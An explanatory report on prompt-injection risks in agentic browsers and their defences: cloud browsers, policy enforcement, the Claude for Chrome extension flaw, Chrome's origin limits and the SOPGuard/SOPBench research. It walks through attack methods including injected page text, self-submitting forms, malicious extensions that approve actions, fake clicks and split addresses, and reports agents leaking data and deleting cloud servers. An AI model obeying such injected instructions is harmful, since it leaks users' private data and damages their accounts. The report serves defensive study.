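Menlo Security combines a cloud browser with controls on what the agent may read. According to *Menlo Agent Runtime Security*, an agent connects through a proxy or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to tools. The browser runs in a disposable container, and Menlo cleans the page before passing it on. The cleaning also covers files and steganography (data hidden inside something else, such as an image), according to *Menlo AI Agent Security*.

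Menlo also masks sensitive data. An agent that summarises customer complaints doesn't need the customers' card numbers, and if the model never receives a number, no injected instruction can make the model reveal it. This protects the data much better than telling the model to keep it secret. Masking works only if the software recognises the data as sensitive and the task doesn't require it. An agent that pays an invoice, for example, needs the supplier's account number, so that number can't be masked.

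The runtime checks whether the agent has permission to use a company application before opening it. Menlo says the runtime limits access to what the assigned task needs and logs everything the agent does. These limits matter more than they would in a browser used only for public pages, because Menlo promotes the runtime for work in customer databases and accounting systems that lack a programming interface. The agent uses the same screens as an employee, so a mistake in the permissions could expose some of the company's most valuable records.

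Menlo's filters could miss an injected instruction, so its promise to customers that their agents' "logic cannot be compromised" is too strong, as is "Architectural Immunity". Masking and narrow permissions are useful because an attacker may compromise the agent's logic.

### Logins in a remote browser

A new cloud browser normally starts signed out of all the user's accounts. An agent can still use it for tasks such as comparing garden sheds. A hostile page could make the agent report a false price or leak something the user typed into the chat, but the agent has no access to the user's bank balance or saved cards.

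Ordering the shed may require an account with the seller. One option is for the user to log in afresh. Browser Run gained this ability in April 2026, as Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* (2026) announced. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes how the automation script pauses and sends the user a link to the live remote browser. The user opens it, types the password and any one-time code, and presses "Done". The script then continues in the logged-in session. The link lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most.

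AgentCore has separate connections for the agent and for a human viewer, as AWS's *Resource and session management* explains. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building AI applications, has one command that pauses the agent while a person works in AgentCore and another that returns control to the agent.

With a fresh login, the password need not pass through the model, but the agent can still use the account. A one-time code shows that the user was present at login, but not that they wanted the agent's later actions. For example, a product description could tell an agent buying a shed to send it to a different address. If the agent complies, the shop receives the order from the user's logged-in account.

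The agent may also be able to read the session cookie, which holds the token that proves the user is logged in. The DevTools Protocol has commands for reading cookies, so a harness that gives the model unrestricted use of the protocol also gives it access to this token. An injected instruction could then make the agent send the token to an attacker, who might use it from another computer. Destroying the cloud browser would not help, because a copied token usually works until it expires or the site cancels it. A harness that offers only actions such as click and type makes this theft much harder.

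Some services keep logins after a browser session ends, so that they don't have to be repeated for every task. AgentCore saves cookies and local storage (data a site keeps in the browser) as a browser profile. AWS's *Using browser profiles* describes logging in once, saving the profile and loading it into later sessions. Browser Use's hosted service works similarly. A later request may get a fresh browser with the saved profile but without the old tabs.

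AWS warns that profiles may contain authentication cookies and tells customers to restrict who can use them. Several sessions can load the same profile at once, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026), so one saved login can give several agents access to an account. The service offers read-only and persistent modes. "Read-only" seems to refer to the stored profile, not to what the agent can do on the website.

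Saving a profile after a task could also preserve the effects of an attack. Trail of Bits showed that a hostile page could make an agent log in to the attacker's account. If that happened in AgentCore and the harness then saved the profile, the new data would overwrite the old, and later sessions would start logged in to that account. Because AgentCore saves only on command, a developer can avoid this by saving right after a supervised login and never after the agent has visited other sites.

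Another approach keeps the credential off the machine. Cloudflare (2026) lets developers route outgoing requests from its sandbox and container products, but not from Browser Run, through their own code. That code could add an access token after the request leaves the sandbox, so the sandbox never holds it. This would prevent theft of the token, but a misled agent could still send harmful requests with the token attached.

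The main advantage of a cloud browser over the user's own is that it doesn't have to be logged in to all of the user's accounts. An everyday browser may be logged in to email, banking and work systems, all of which an agent could then reach. A remote browser with a single fresh login to the shed shop exposes only the shop account, though that could still be costly. Loading a profile with all of the user's logins removes this advantage.

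### A separate browsing context

Trail of Bits recommends the same kind of separation for agentic browsers. It says an agent's tools should not act as the user or see the user's data. They should run in a separate browser instance or a minimal, sandboxed engine, without the user's cookies, history or local storage. A cloud browser with no logins meets this description, and a second browser on the user's own computer could too.

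Keeping the agent's browser separate from the user's prevents two of the firm's four classes of violation. The agent cannot bring private data from the user's accounts into the chat (CTX_IN), because it has no access to those accounts. It also cannot change the state of the user's browser (REV_CTX_IN). If a hostile page opens a login link for the attacker's account, only the agent's browser is logged in there, so the user is unlikely to type private information into that account by mistake. A page also cannot fill the user's browsing history with illegal sites, another attack the testers demonstrated.

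INJECTION and CTX_OUT remain possible. In one test, which did not involve a login, a document led an agent to accept the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. In another, the agent put the user's name, taken from the chat, into a web address and opened it. Using a separate browser would not have prevented either result.

Another test shows a difference between using a separate browser on the user's laptop and using one on a server. The attacker used injected text to tell the agent to search for nearby restaurants, work out which city had the most results and send back that city's name. A second browser on the laptop would remove any personalisation tied to the user's search account, but the search engine could still estimate the location from the laptop's network address. A cloud browser would normally show a data centre's address, so the attacker would probably learn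 the wrong city.

Trail of Bits acknowledges that an agent loses much of its convenience when it cannot use the services the user is logged in to. For example, it can research a flight but can't check it against the user's calendar. The firm suggests asking the user to log in again inside the agent's browser when a task needs private access, and accepts that this adds friction.

Each new login also restores the risk for that site. In the firm's test with a hostile Instagram message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and could send them out through Instagram's own chat. The attack could still have worked in a separate browser if the user had logged in to Instagram there, because the hostile message, the private data and the means of sending that data out were all in the same account.

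## Policy code inside the page, the extension and the browser

A cloud browser can keep an agent away from the user's accounts, but much office work happens in accounts an employee already has open. Employers who want to control that work can use in-page enforcement in the employee's own browser.

Seraphic sells software that injects a script into every page, and LayerX sells a security extension. Palo Alto Networks (Prisma Browser), Google (a business version of Chrome) and Island offer managed browsers, whose rules the employer sets centrally.

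Larger companies bought both of the smaller products in 2026. CrowdStrike announced in January that it would buy Seraphic. Montenegro (2026), in *As CrowdStrike Buys Seraphic*, put the price at $400–420 million. By July the technology was part of its Falcon Secure Access product, according to CrowdStrike (2026). Akamai (2026) completed its purchase of LayerX on 2 July for about $205 million. Such products may attract buyers because even leading tools for monitoring employees' computers have little information about activity inside the browser unless the employer adds a component there, usually an extension (Forrester, *CrowdStrike’s Planned Acquisition Of Seraphic Highlights The Need To Address Endpoint Risks*).

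### One rule in three places

Suppose an employer forbids pasting customer records into unapproved sites. An employee copies forty rows from the company's sales database and pastes them into a free charting website.

When someone pastes, the browser sends the page a "paste" event containing the text. A security script that loads before the page's own code can receive this event first. It compares the site's origin with the approved list and searches the text for signs of customer records, such as account numbers. If it finds any, it cancels the event, and the text never enters the form.

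A page can also read the clipboard by calling a function. The security script replaces this function with a wrapper, which runs the check and calls the original only if the text passes. The script can also wrap the functions a page uses to send data to its server. Seraphic's *Comparing Browser Security vs RBI* describes in general terms a JavaScript component that works this way, controlling web functions and the movement of data from within the page, but does not list the functions the component covers.

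The injected script can read the text and its destination, but it may have no record of where the text came from. A copy of the script also runs in the sales database, but the same-origin policy stops the copy on the chart site from reading anything stored there. The copy on the chart site has to identify customer records by their content or use a component outside the page.

An extension has such a component in its background script, which serves the whole browser, while its content scripts run in individual pages. When the employee copies the rows, the content script in the sales database can send the background script a fingerprint of the text. When the employee pastes them into the chart site, the content script there queries the background script for a match and cancels the paste if it finds one. The rule can then stop text from the sales database even if it contains no recognisable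 account number. Chrome allows any extension to work this way, though LayerX's may work differently.

A managed browser can check a paste earlier and block it before the page receives any event, because the browser itself handles the keystroke, reads the clipboard and passes the text to the page. It can also consider which tab the text came from and which work account the employee is using.

The browser can pause a paste instead of blocking it. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* (2026) gives the example of requiring a person's approval before data moves from an approved application to an unapproved one. This suits rules with legitimate exceptions, but an employee who approves twenty requests a day may stop reading them.

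Google applies its data rules to agents as well as people, so an agent can't access or export data that the employee has no permission to access or export (Berschadski, 2026, *Future Mode Part 2*). This is a sensible minimum, but if an employee may export the whole customer list, so may their agent, even after a prompt injection. Palo Alto lets administrators write separate rules for agents, which could be stricter, but these work only if the browser can tell an agent's input from a person's.

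### Tampering and gaps in coverage

An injected script that wraps functions shares a JavaScript environment with the page's own scripts. A hostile page can replace the built-in functions that the security script depends on, so that a search for account numbers always finds nothing. To guard against this, a carefully written product saves the original functions before the page's code runs.

A newly created frame has its own copies of the browser's functions, which the security product has not yet wrapped. So does a worker, a script that a page runs in the background. The product has to run its code in each frame and worker before the page can use it, and missing one may be enough to let data out.

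How much this matters depends on who runs the site. The owner of the chart site probably doesn't know the rule exists, and a simple check will stop the careless paste. But the operator of a phishing page aimed at company data has a reason to look for the gaps.

Chrome normally gives an extension's content scripts their own JavaScript environment, so a page cannot replace their functions. But the page and the extension share the same DOM, so the page can still relabel a button or generate a fake click. To detect fake clicks, the extension has to check the flag that the browser sets on real input.

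A content script that runs in its own environment cannot wrap the functions the page calls. An extension can place a second script in the page's environment to do that, but this script is as exposed as any other injected script. Chrome also blocks extensions from some of its own pages and from other extensions' pages. An employee can remove an extension unless the employer has prevented its removal.

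Page scripts can't alter a managed browser's code without an exploit, and the browser's maker can add checks to every tab, download, extension and built-in panel. No other position covers as much, but the checks apply only inside that browser. An employee can avoid them by opening the sales database in a different browser, unless the company accepts logins only from the managed one.

Switching browsers is an obstacle. Help Net Security's *Akamai to acquire LayerX for $205 million* contrasts LayerX, which supports the most popular browsers, with proprietary browsers that organisations have to switch to. Seraphic says its script also works in existing browsers, and it offers a hardened browser for contractors and people using their own devices. CrowdStrike promotes Seraphic's technology as a way to protect contractors' sessions without installing CrowdStrike's full monitoring software on their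 computers.

### Exploits still run locally

In all three arrangements, the page's code runs on the employee's computer, which can be a serious risk. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes an unreleased model that built a chain of Chrome exploits, which let a web page run a program on the user's computer after one click.

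Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes a Chrome attack chain that began with a flaw in V8 and ended outside the browser's sandbox. On a Mac with a standard Chrome set-up, just loading the attack page opened the Calculator app. Google assigned 62 vulnerability numbers to the model's Chrome findings, including 13 for sandbox escapes and 21 for flaws in the renderer. Google had fixed them all by Chrome 156, but the fixes protect only people who have updated. A managed browser built on Chromium needs the same fixes.

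Whether policy code survives an exploit depends on where it runs. Injected scripts and content scripts run in the renderer, so an attacker who controls the renderer can bypass them. A check in the browser's main process can survive a compromised renderer, but not a full sandbox escape. With remote isolation, an exploit chain that escapes the sandbox would run the attacker's code on a server instead of the user's computer.

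Seraphic claims that its product stops exploits for unknown flaws and prevents memory corruption. The claim has some basis, because a script that runs first can disable or alter functions that exploits commonly use. But the script runs on the same JavaScript engine that the exploit attacks and has no direct control over the engine's memory. It may break many exploits and still not reliably stop a new one.

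Seraphic also advertises "near-zero latency" and, in the same comparison, "no latency", but gives no measurement for either. CrowdStrike repeated the claim when it announced an award from the analyst firm Frost & Sullivan, but the award is not a measurement of speed either. Low delay is plausible because the page does not pass through a remote browser. The checks must still take some time, and searching a large block of pasted text takes longer than comparing a web address with a list.

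### The side panel's blind spot

A rule about pasting, like the clipboard controls in isolation services, misses an agent that types the rows into the chart site. To stop this, the security product has to check text as it enters the form or as it is sent to the site's server. That check can still miss the data if the agent has rewritten it. For example, a paragraph naming the company's ten largest customers contains no account numbers and would not match a fingerprint of the original rows.

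The employee may not need the chart site. Many agentic browsers have an AI panel beside the page, and the employee can open it on the sales database and ask for a chart. The harness captures the records and sends them to the model's servers without a paste or a change to any form on the page.

Eshed (2026), in *LayerX Announces The First Dedicated Solution for Agentic Browser Protection*, points out that this panel stays open across tabs and is not part of the page's DOM. Because the panel belongs to the browser or to an extension, a script injected into the sales database could examine every element on the page without finding the panel or the question typed into it.

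Eshed, who co-founded and runs LayerX, says that tools for inspecting web traffic also miss the panel. This claim is less certain, because a company that decrypts its employees' traffic might be able to read the panel's messages to the model if the browser accepts the decryption and the company can interpret the format.

According to Eshed, LayerX can disable or restrict the panel, especially while an employee is using sensitive company sites. The announcement doesn't explain how LayerX controls a panel in another company's browser. Control is easier for the maker of a managed browser, which can build the check into the panel. Palo Alto says Prisma Browser monitors the content its agents work with and lets the employer choose the AI model.

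Banning agentic browsers does not entirely avoid the problem. Palo Alto notes that the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now. Blocking Comet or Atlas is fairly simple, but Chrome also has a Gemini panel, and few companies could easily do without Chrome.

The table shows what each position allows by design. A particular product may cover less.

| How the records leave | Injected script | Extension | Managed browser |
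|---|---|---|---|
| The employee pastes them into a site | Can block | Can block | Can block |
| An agent types them into a site | Can block if it checks typed text or requests | Can block if it checks typed text or requests | Can block if the rule covers agents |
| The built-in AI panel reads them | Cannot detect through the page | Cannot detect through the page; LayerX says it can restrict the panel | Can block if the maker adds a check |
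| Another extension reads them | Generally cannot detect | Has limited ways to detect | Can restrict the extension's access |
| The employee opens them in another browser | Can block only if installed there | Can block only if installed there | Cannot block |

The separation that hides the panel from security scripts also prevents a hostile page from reading the user's conversation there or pressing an "approve" button. However, Palo Alto also found a flaw in Chrome that let an extension hijack the Gemini panel.

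### The flaw in Claude's Chrome extension

In May 2026, LayerX disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The extension trusted messages from any script running on claude.ai, Anthropic's website. Other extensions can run scripts there, and those scripts share the site's origin. Claude for Chrome did not distinguish them from Anthropic's code, so a malicious extension could give Claude instructions as if they came from the user.

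LayerX used the flaw to make Claude share a Google Drive file with an outsider and take source code from a private GitHub repository. In another demonstration, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the attacking script could approve them itself. The script could also relabel parts of a page so that a file-sharing button looked harmless.

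SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* reported the flaw under the name ClaudeBleed. The attack worked only if the user had installed a malicious extension. LayerX stresses that this extension needed no special permissions, which is a little misleading, because it had to run a script on claude.ai and Chrome normally warns about that kind of access at installation. LayerX sells protection against risky extensions, so it had a commercial interest in the finding.

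LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that a coming release would remove the code that received the messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that code but required the user to approve sensitive actions in Claude's side panel, where the attacking extension could not press the approval button.

This was only a partial fix. The original attack still worked on users in "Act without asking" mode, because they received no approval request. LayerX also found a way to start a separate panel session that skipped approvals in every mode.

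Anthropic then limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026). Attackers could no longer write Claude's instructions, which greatly reduced the possible damage. But three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. Manifold Security found that another extension could start them with a fake click, because Anthropic's code did not check the browser flag that marks real user input.

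In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. The fault was in the extension, so the choice of Claude model made no difference.

The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 and confirmed the weakness was still there. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report as part of the earlier problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It later marked its internal report on that problem as resolved, but had not patched the fake click as of 14 July. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published on 26 August, does not mention the flaw, so it is unclear whether a later version fixes it.

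Since the August release, Claude automatically approves actions it judges safe, unless the user turns this off. A classifier, a model trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones, compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the extension may also pause a flagged action and ask the user.

With these safeguards, attacks in Anthropic's current test succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against Opus 5. This is strong evidence that the safeguards work against hostile text in web content, but the test did not cover commands from another extension. If such an extension can still start the Gmail task, the classifier may treat the task as the user's own request, and reading Gmail would be consistent with that request. Manual approval would give the user a chance to notice a task they had not started.

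Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed in November that an extension controlling claude.ai could also reach outside the browser and run programs through Claude's desktop application. The attack used a feature called Dispatch, which Anthropic is retiring.

A rule against pasting customer records into unapproved sites would not have prevented LayerX's Google Drive demonstration, because Claude used the user's own login and the sharing function of a site that many employers approve. Restricting which extensions employees may install would have been more useful. It would keep out an unapproved extension, but an approved one could still turn malicious in a later update. Berschadski lists control over extensions' permissions among Chrome Enterprise's features.

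## Limiting which websites an agent can read and act on

A rule that covers only pasting, or only one extension, still lets an agent carry information between any two sites it can open. Browser makers and researchers have designed broader limits on which origins an agent may read during a task and where it may put what it has read. They modeled these limits on the same-origin policy because it already restricts page scripts this way.

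### Tests of seven agentic browsers

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examines how agents treat the boundary between origins. It reports the University of Washington tests that Darinor described, which covered Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity's Comet in late January and early February 2026.

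The researchers built small web pages about a fictional Alice. The main page said she liked cats. It contained a frame, a second page embedded in the first, from another domain that said she liked horses. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice liked. An answer that included horses showed that the agent had read content from both domains. When an agent failed, they repeated the test at least three times in fresh chats.

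Four agents read the frame: Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Comet, and Atlas in Agent Mode, which let it act on pages. The others read no frames, even those from the page's own origin. Firefox was the most cautious, because its model received only the main page's text, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. Edge was less consistent, because Copilot ignored frames but freely read open tabs from other origins.

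Reading two origins is harmless unless a hostile page can make the agent do something with what it has read. In one test, each agent was asked to take any actions specified on a page that plainly instructed agents to type words into two boxes. Atlas in Agent Mode complied. Claude, Comet and Chrome refused, and the remaining products seemed unable to type into pages.

The researchers then carried out a complete data theft on Atlas. The attacker's page contained a frame from another origin, a form that submitted itself, and instructions for the agent to include the frame's contents in any summary and type the summary into the form. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas followed the instructions, and the form sent the frame's contents to the attacker's server.

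The theft also worked in the other direction, with a hostile frame stealing from the page around it. This version is more worrying because an ordinary page with private information may well contain an advertisement in a frame. Stealing from a framed page is often harder, since many sites with private information refuse to load inside a frame and browsers often withhold the user's cookies from framed pages.

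Of the four browsers that Darinor counted as vulnerable, only Atlas leaked data. The other three met the preconditions, since they could read across origins and type into a page, but the researchers had no injection that worked on them and did not try to develop a sophisticated one. They established that the model's resistance to injection was the main protection in those three browsers for one site's data against another site.

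Claude for Chrome could also run JavaScript in any page or frame, which could make an attack worse. The researchers got it to alter a page using instructions in a frame from another origin, but only after the user typed "Yes". Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords displayed as dots.

Chat memory can mix information from different origins even without an injection. Atlas, Chrome and Comet could draw on earlier chats about other sites, and Comet listed animals it had gathered from several of the test pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that an agent could pick up a false telephone number from a phishing page and give it to the user weeks later, when they ask for their bank's number.

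The researchers gave all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not answered by publication. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete, working prompt injection. This reason is weak because OpenAI had written only weeks before the tests that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the researchers were arguing that the separation between sites should not depend on solving it.

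The paper recommends avoiding agentic browsers for now. On their project page, updated in April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution instead, and warn particularly about Claude for Chrome.

OpenAI has since discontinued ChatGPT Atlas, the browser that the University of Washington researchers attacked. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported in July that it would close on 9 August. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026), much of what Atlas did was moving to the ChatGPT app, a new cloud browser for agents and a Chrome extension. The researchers' results don't show whether those replacements isolate origins any better than Atlas did.

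### Chrome's two sets of origins

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, which gives each task its own list of permitted sites. The planner (the model that decides what to do next) proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides which are relevant to the user's task. The gating function does not see untrusted web content, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly.

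The design divides permitted origins into two sets. The agent may read content from read-only origins but may not click or type there. On read-writable origins, it may also click and type.

Suppose the user asks the agent to check a shed's dimensions on the manufacturer's site and then put the shed in a basket at a shop. The manufacturer's site could be read-only and the shop's site read-writable, while the agent could neither read nor act on the user's bank site. If the manufacturer's page contained an advertisement in a frame from a third origin, the browser would leave the frame out of what it sends to the model, so the model would not read any injection in the advertisement. An injection in the manufacturer's own text could still mislead the agent, but the agent could act only on the shop's site.

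The agent may also use pages the user has chosen to share in the session. For tools that work outside web pages, the design separates calls that read from calls that write and checks that each call suits the task.

Trail of Bits showed that an agent can leak data just by opening an address, so navigation needs its own checks. Before the agent moves to an origin outside the readable set, a model checks that the origin is relevant. The same check applies when a page redirects the browser. If the planner wrote the address, Chrome also applies a fixed rule that permits only known, public addresses. This rule should block an address that the agent made up by adding the user's city to an attacker's domain.

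Parker does not define "known" or "public". An attacker might be able to publish a page for every large city, wait until those addresses count as known, and then use an injection to tell the agent to open the page for the user's city. The relevance check, which relies on a model's judgement, would have to stop this. Google uses similar fixed rules on outgoing links for the Gemini agent it runs in its own cloud, according to its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*.

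The other main part of the design is the User Alignment Critic, a second model that reviews each action after the planner proposes it. The Critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content. If the action does not serve the user's goal, the Critic vetoes it and returns the reason to the planner. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user. These checks work alongside confirmations for sensitive steps and a rule that keeps stored passwords from the model.

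Keeping the Critic away from the page protects it but also limits what it can detect. If the user asked for a shed, "add to basket" is a reasonable action, and the Critic may approve it even if a planted review steered the agent to a worse, more expensive shed. An attacker may also be able to influence the wording of the proposal the Critic reviews, because the planner writes it after reading the page. Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the Critic "directly", which seems about right.

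### What Google has released

When Parker described this design on 8 December 2025, Google had built a simpler version of the origin limits that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker does not explain how that version treated sites the agent only needed to read. Users did not have it yet, and in mid-January *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) still described the release of the agent functions to preview users as upcoming.

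Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives the example of planning a family trip by comparing prices on several airline and hotel sites. Google also offers auto browse to eligible US users of Workspace, its office software.

Bawa's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* reports that by April the Chrome team was adjusting its defences in response to real use. In August, Berschadski described the Critic as part of auto browse and wrote that Chrome limits an agent to origins strictly relevant to its task. Neither source mentions a separate set of read-only origins, so it is unclear whether Chrome now lets an agent read a site but not act on it.

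It is also unclear whether Chrome hides unrelated frames. In the University of Washington tests, around the time of the launch, Chrome's agent read the frame from another origin, which is consistent with the simpler version. But the user in those tests had asked about the whole page, so a working gating function might have allowed the frame as relevant.

The best outside evidence comes from the security company Zenity, which presented attacks on five agentic browsers at the Black Hat conference in August. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reports that Chrome did best. The testers struggled to get Gemini to open a malicious address and succeeded only by splitting the address into pieces for the model to reassemble. Some check on addresses was evidently working, though the report does not identify it. The testers also made Gemini delete a user's rented servers at Amazon Web Services. Google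 was the only one of the five makers to fix every flaw Zenity reported.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a simulated web on which engineers plant injections in text, images and screen-reader labels, then observe what auto browse does. A proxy supplies imitation sites under real web addresses, partly to keep the agent from detecting that it is in a test.

### Trail of Bits' rule and a task with two shops

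Chrome's limits depend on models judging relevance correctly. Trail of Bits proposes a rule that doesn't require this judgement. The browser keeps a list of the origins that have contributed to a conversation. Each page an agent loads adds its origin, and each attached file counts as a separate origin. The length of the list determines which requests the agent may make.

| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
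|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

The last row is strict because, once a model has read text from several origins, nobody can tell which of them influenced its next request. The rule would stop the serious leak that Trail of Bits demonstrated, because an agent that had read an attacker's page could not then open a site where the user has an account.

It would also stop a lot of ordinary shopping. Suppose the user asks the agent to compare the price of a shed at two shops and put the cheaper one in the basket. The conversation starts with no origins, so the agent can open the first shop. Once it has read the price there, it can make requests only to that shop, and the browser blocks the second.

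The user could open both product pages and attach them to the chat. The agent could then compare the prices and tell the user which shop is cheaper, but it could not add anything to a basket because the list would contain two origins. The user would have to start a new chat and name the cheaper shop, transferring the information between sites by hand.

The restriction is worse for tasks that start with a web search, because Trail of Bits recommends treating search results as content from several origins and allowing a search only in a conversation that has no content from any origin yet. After searching for garden sheds, the agent could describe the results but not open them. Even a purchase from a single shop could fail if the shop takes payment on a different host name, which would be a different origin.

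The rule as written is strict but has gaps. Text that the user types has no origin. If a user mentions a home address in the chat and then asks for a summary of a page on an attacker's server, the list contains only the attacker's origin. The agent may send requests there, and an injection could tell it to include the home address. The rule would block Trail of Bits' demonstration, which kept the hostile instructions on GitHub and sent the data to another site, but an attacker could easily host the instructions and receive the data at the same origin. The rule would also not stop the firm's Instagram attack, which stayed within one origin.

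Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research. For the short term, besides the separate browser, it suggests replacing general browsing tools with one tool for each service, such as a Gmail tool. This reduces what an attacker can reach but could require dozens of tools and would leave out less common sites. The firm also suggests showing users the exact text the model will receive so they can spot hidden instructions, but admits that few people will read a long document carefully before they click.

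### Following data with SOPGuard

Trail of Bits' rule treats everything the agent writes as if all the listed origins had contributed to it. Tracking individual pieces of data would let the agent do more. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built SOPGuard, which tracks data this way, and added it to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser.

Suppose an agent reads an email containing the user's phone number. Later in the same conversation, the user asks it to answer a question about sheds on Reddit, where a post contains an instruction to include the number in its reply.

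When the agent reads the email, SOPGuard saves the text in a database and labels it with the email site's origin. It labels the Reddit page in the same way. Each entry also has a field for the earlier entries it came from, which is empty for text taken straight from a page.

After the agent produces a response, SOPGuard prompts the model to list the new pieces of data in the response and the saved entries used for each. Each new piece gets the union of those entries' origin labels, so an average of prices from two shops carries the origins of both.

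Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's labels in its database. If it finds no match, it prompts the model to trace the text to its sources. It then compares the labels with the page's origin and holds the action if any label differs. The reply with the telephone number carries the email site's label, which does not match Reddit. A pop-up shows the user the two origins, and the agent types the reply only if the user clicks "Approve".

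The comparison is mechanical, but the labels depend on the same model the attacker is trying to mislead. Wang and colleagues considered a cautious alternative that gives every response the labels of every site in the conversation. They rejected it because a reply based entirely on one site would set off a warning if the agent had visited any other site earlier.

To test SOPGuard, the researchers compared the model's labels with those of human annotators, scoring each pair by the number of origins in both sets divided by the number in either. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with two to ten origins, and GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight. An extra label causes a needless warning, but a missing one can let private data through, so the researchers warn that SOPGuard may not suit weaker models.

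An attacker who knows how SOPGuard works can aim an injection at the labelling step. The injected text has to make the model both leak the data and attribute it to the wrong site. On 100 sampled cases, hand-written attacks of this kind did little to raise the success rate, while automatically refined ones raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. The researchers acknowledge that better attacks may exist.

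SOPGuard runs its check when the agent uses tools that write into a page, such as those for filling in a field. It may therefore miss data that the agent sends by putting it in a web address and opening that address. Chrome's rule on known addresses covers this case.

### What SOPBench measured

Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often agents carry private data from one origin to another. It combines ten kinds of site that hold private information, including banks, email and pharmacies, with five sites where other people could see a leak: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations that GPT-5.4 generated, so no real person's data was at risk.

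In each run, the user first asks the agent to do something with private information on one site. The user then sends the agent to a second site for an ordinary task, such as replying to a comment, and there an attacker uses an injection to ask for the private information. The researchers counted only leaks in which the agent typed exactly the data the attacker wanted, not partial leaks.

The tests covered five browsers and six models. VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS are open-source, so the researchers could automate 100 runs for each of the 50 combinations. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand and completed three runs for each combination.

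VisualWebArena and SeeAct, the two older systems, leaked in more than half of the runs for most combinations. BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 varied much more with hand-written injections. It leaked in 3% of runs from a personnel site to Reddit, but in every run that ended at Google Forms, except those that began at the personnel site. The difference is probably because the attacker may own the whole form on Google Forms, and the user has asked the agent to fill in boxes.

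Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of its 150 runs. Comet leaked in 61% to 67% of its runs, depending on the model (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). Three runs per combination are far too few to compare combinations, but the totals clearly show that both products often leaked.

Attacks succeeded more often when a second model rewrote the injection and kept the versions that worked. This raised the success rate for one SeeAct combination from 42% to 84%, and the lowest rate for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 from 3% to 31%. The researchers did not try it on Comet or Atlas. In a smaller test on saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS leaked data in 40% to 100% of runs, so the imitation pages don't seem to have exaggerated the problem.

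These rates are for older models, and Anthropic's later result for Claude Opus 5 suggests that a current model could do far better. SOPBench also makes the attack easier, because the private data is already in the conversation when the agent reads the injection. The attacker doesn't first have to send the agent to a site such as the user's bank to get it.

Agents also leaked private data without an attacker. In one test, a public page contained a private page in a frame, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and type the summary into a text box. BrowserOS copied private data into the box every time, with all three models. It never did so when it visited the two pages separately and neither contained an injection. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often such leaks happen in ordinary use, and some users who asked for a summary of the whole page might have wanted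 the frame included.

With SOPGuard running, the leak rate in the main tests fell to 0.00, with and without an attacker. This means that SOPGuard held every unauthorised transfer in the benchmark for approval. The result does not show whether users would have approved those transfers. Once a user approves a transfer, it no longer counts as a violation, even if an injection prompted the request.

SOPGuard had little effect on task success and added between 2% and 6% to running time. With o3, the score on REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites, fell from 0.534 to 0.528, while the score on WebArena-Infinity, a harder set, rose from 0.400 to 0.412. None of the differences was statistically significant. BrowserOS completed all 100 harmless SOPBench tasks with and without SOPGuard.

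Those 100 tasks involved pages from different origins, but *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of SOPBench's legitimate tasks need data to move between origins. The benchmark therefore can't show how much a control that interrupts such transfers would disrupt legitimate work.

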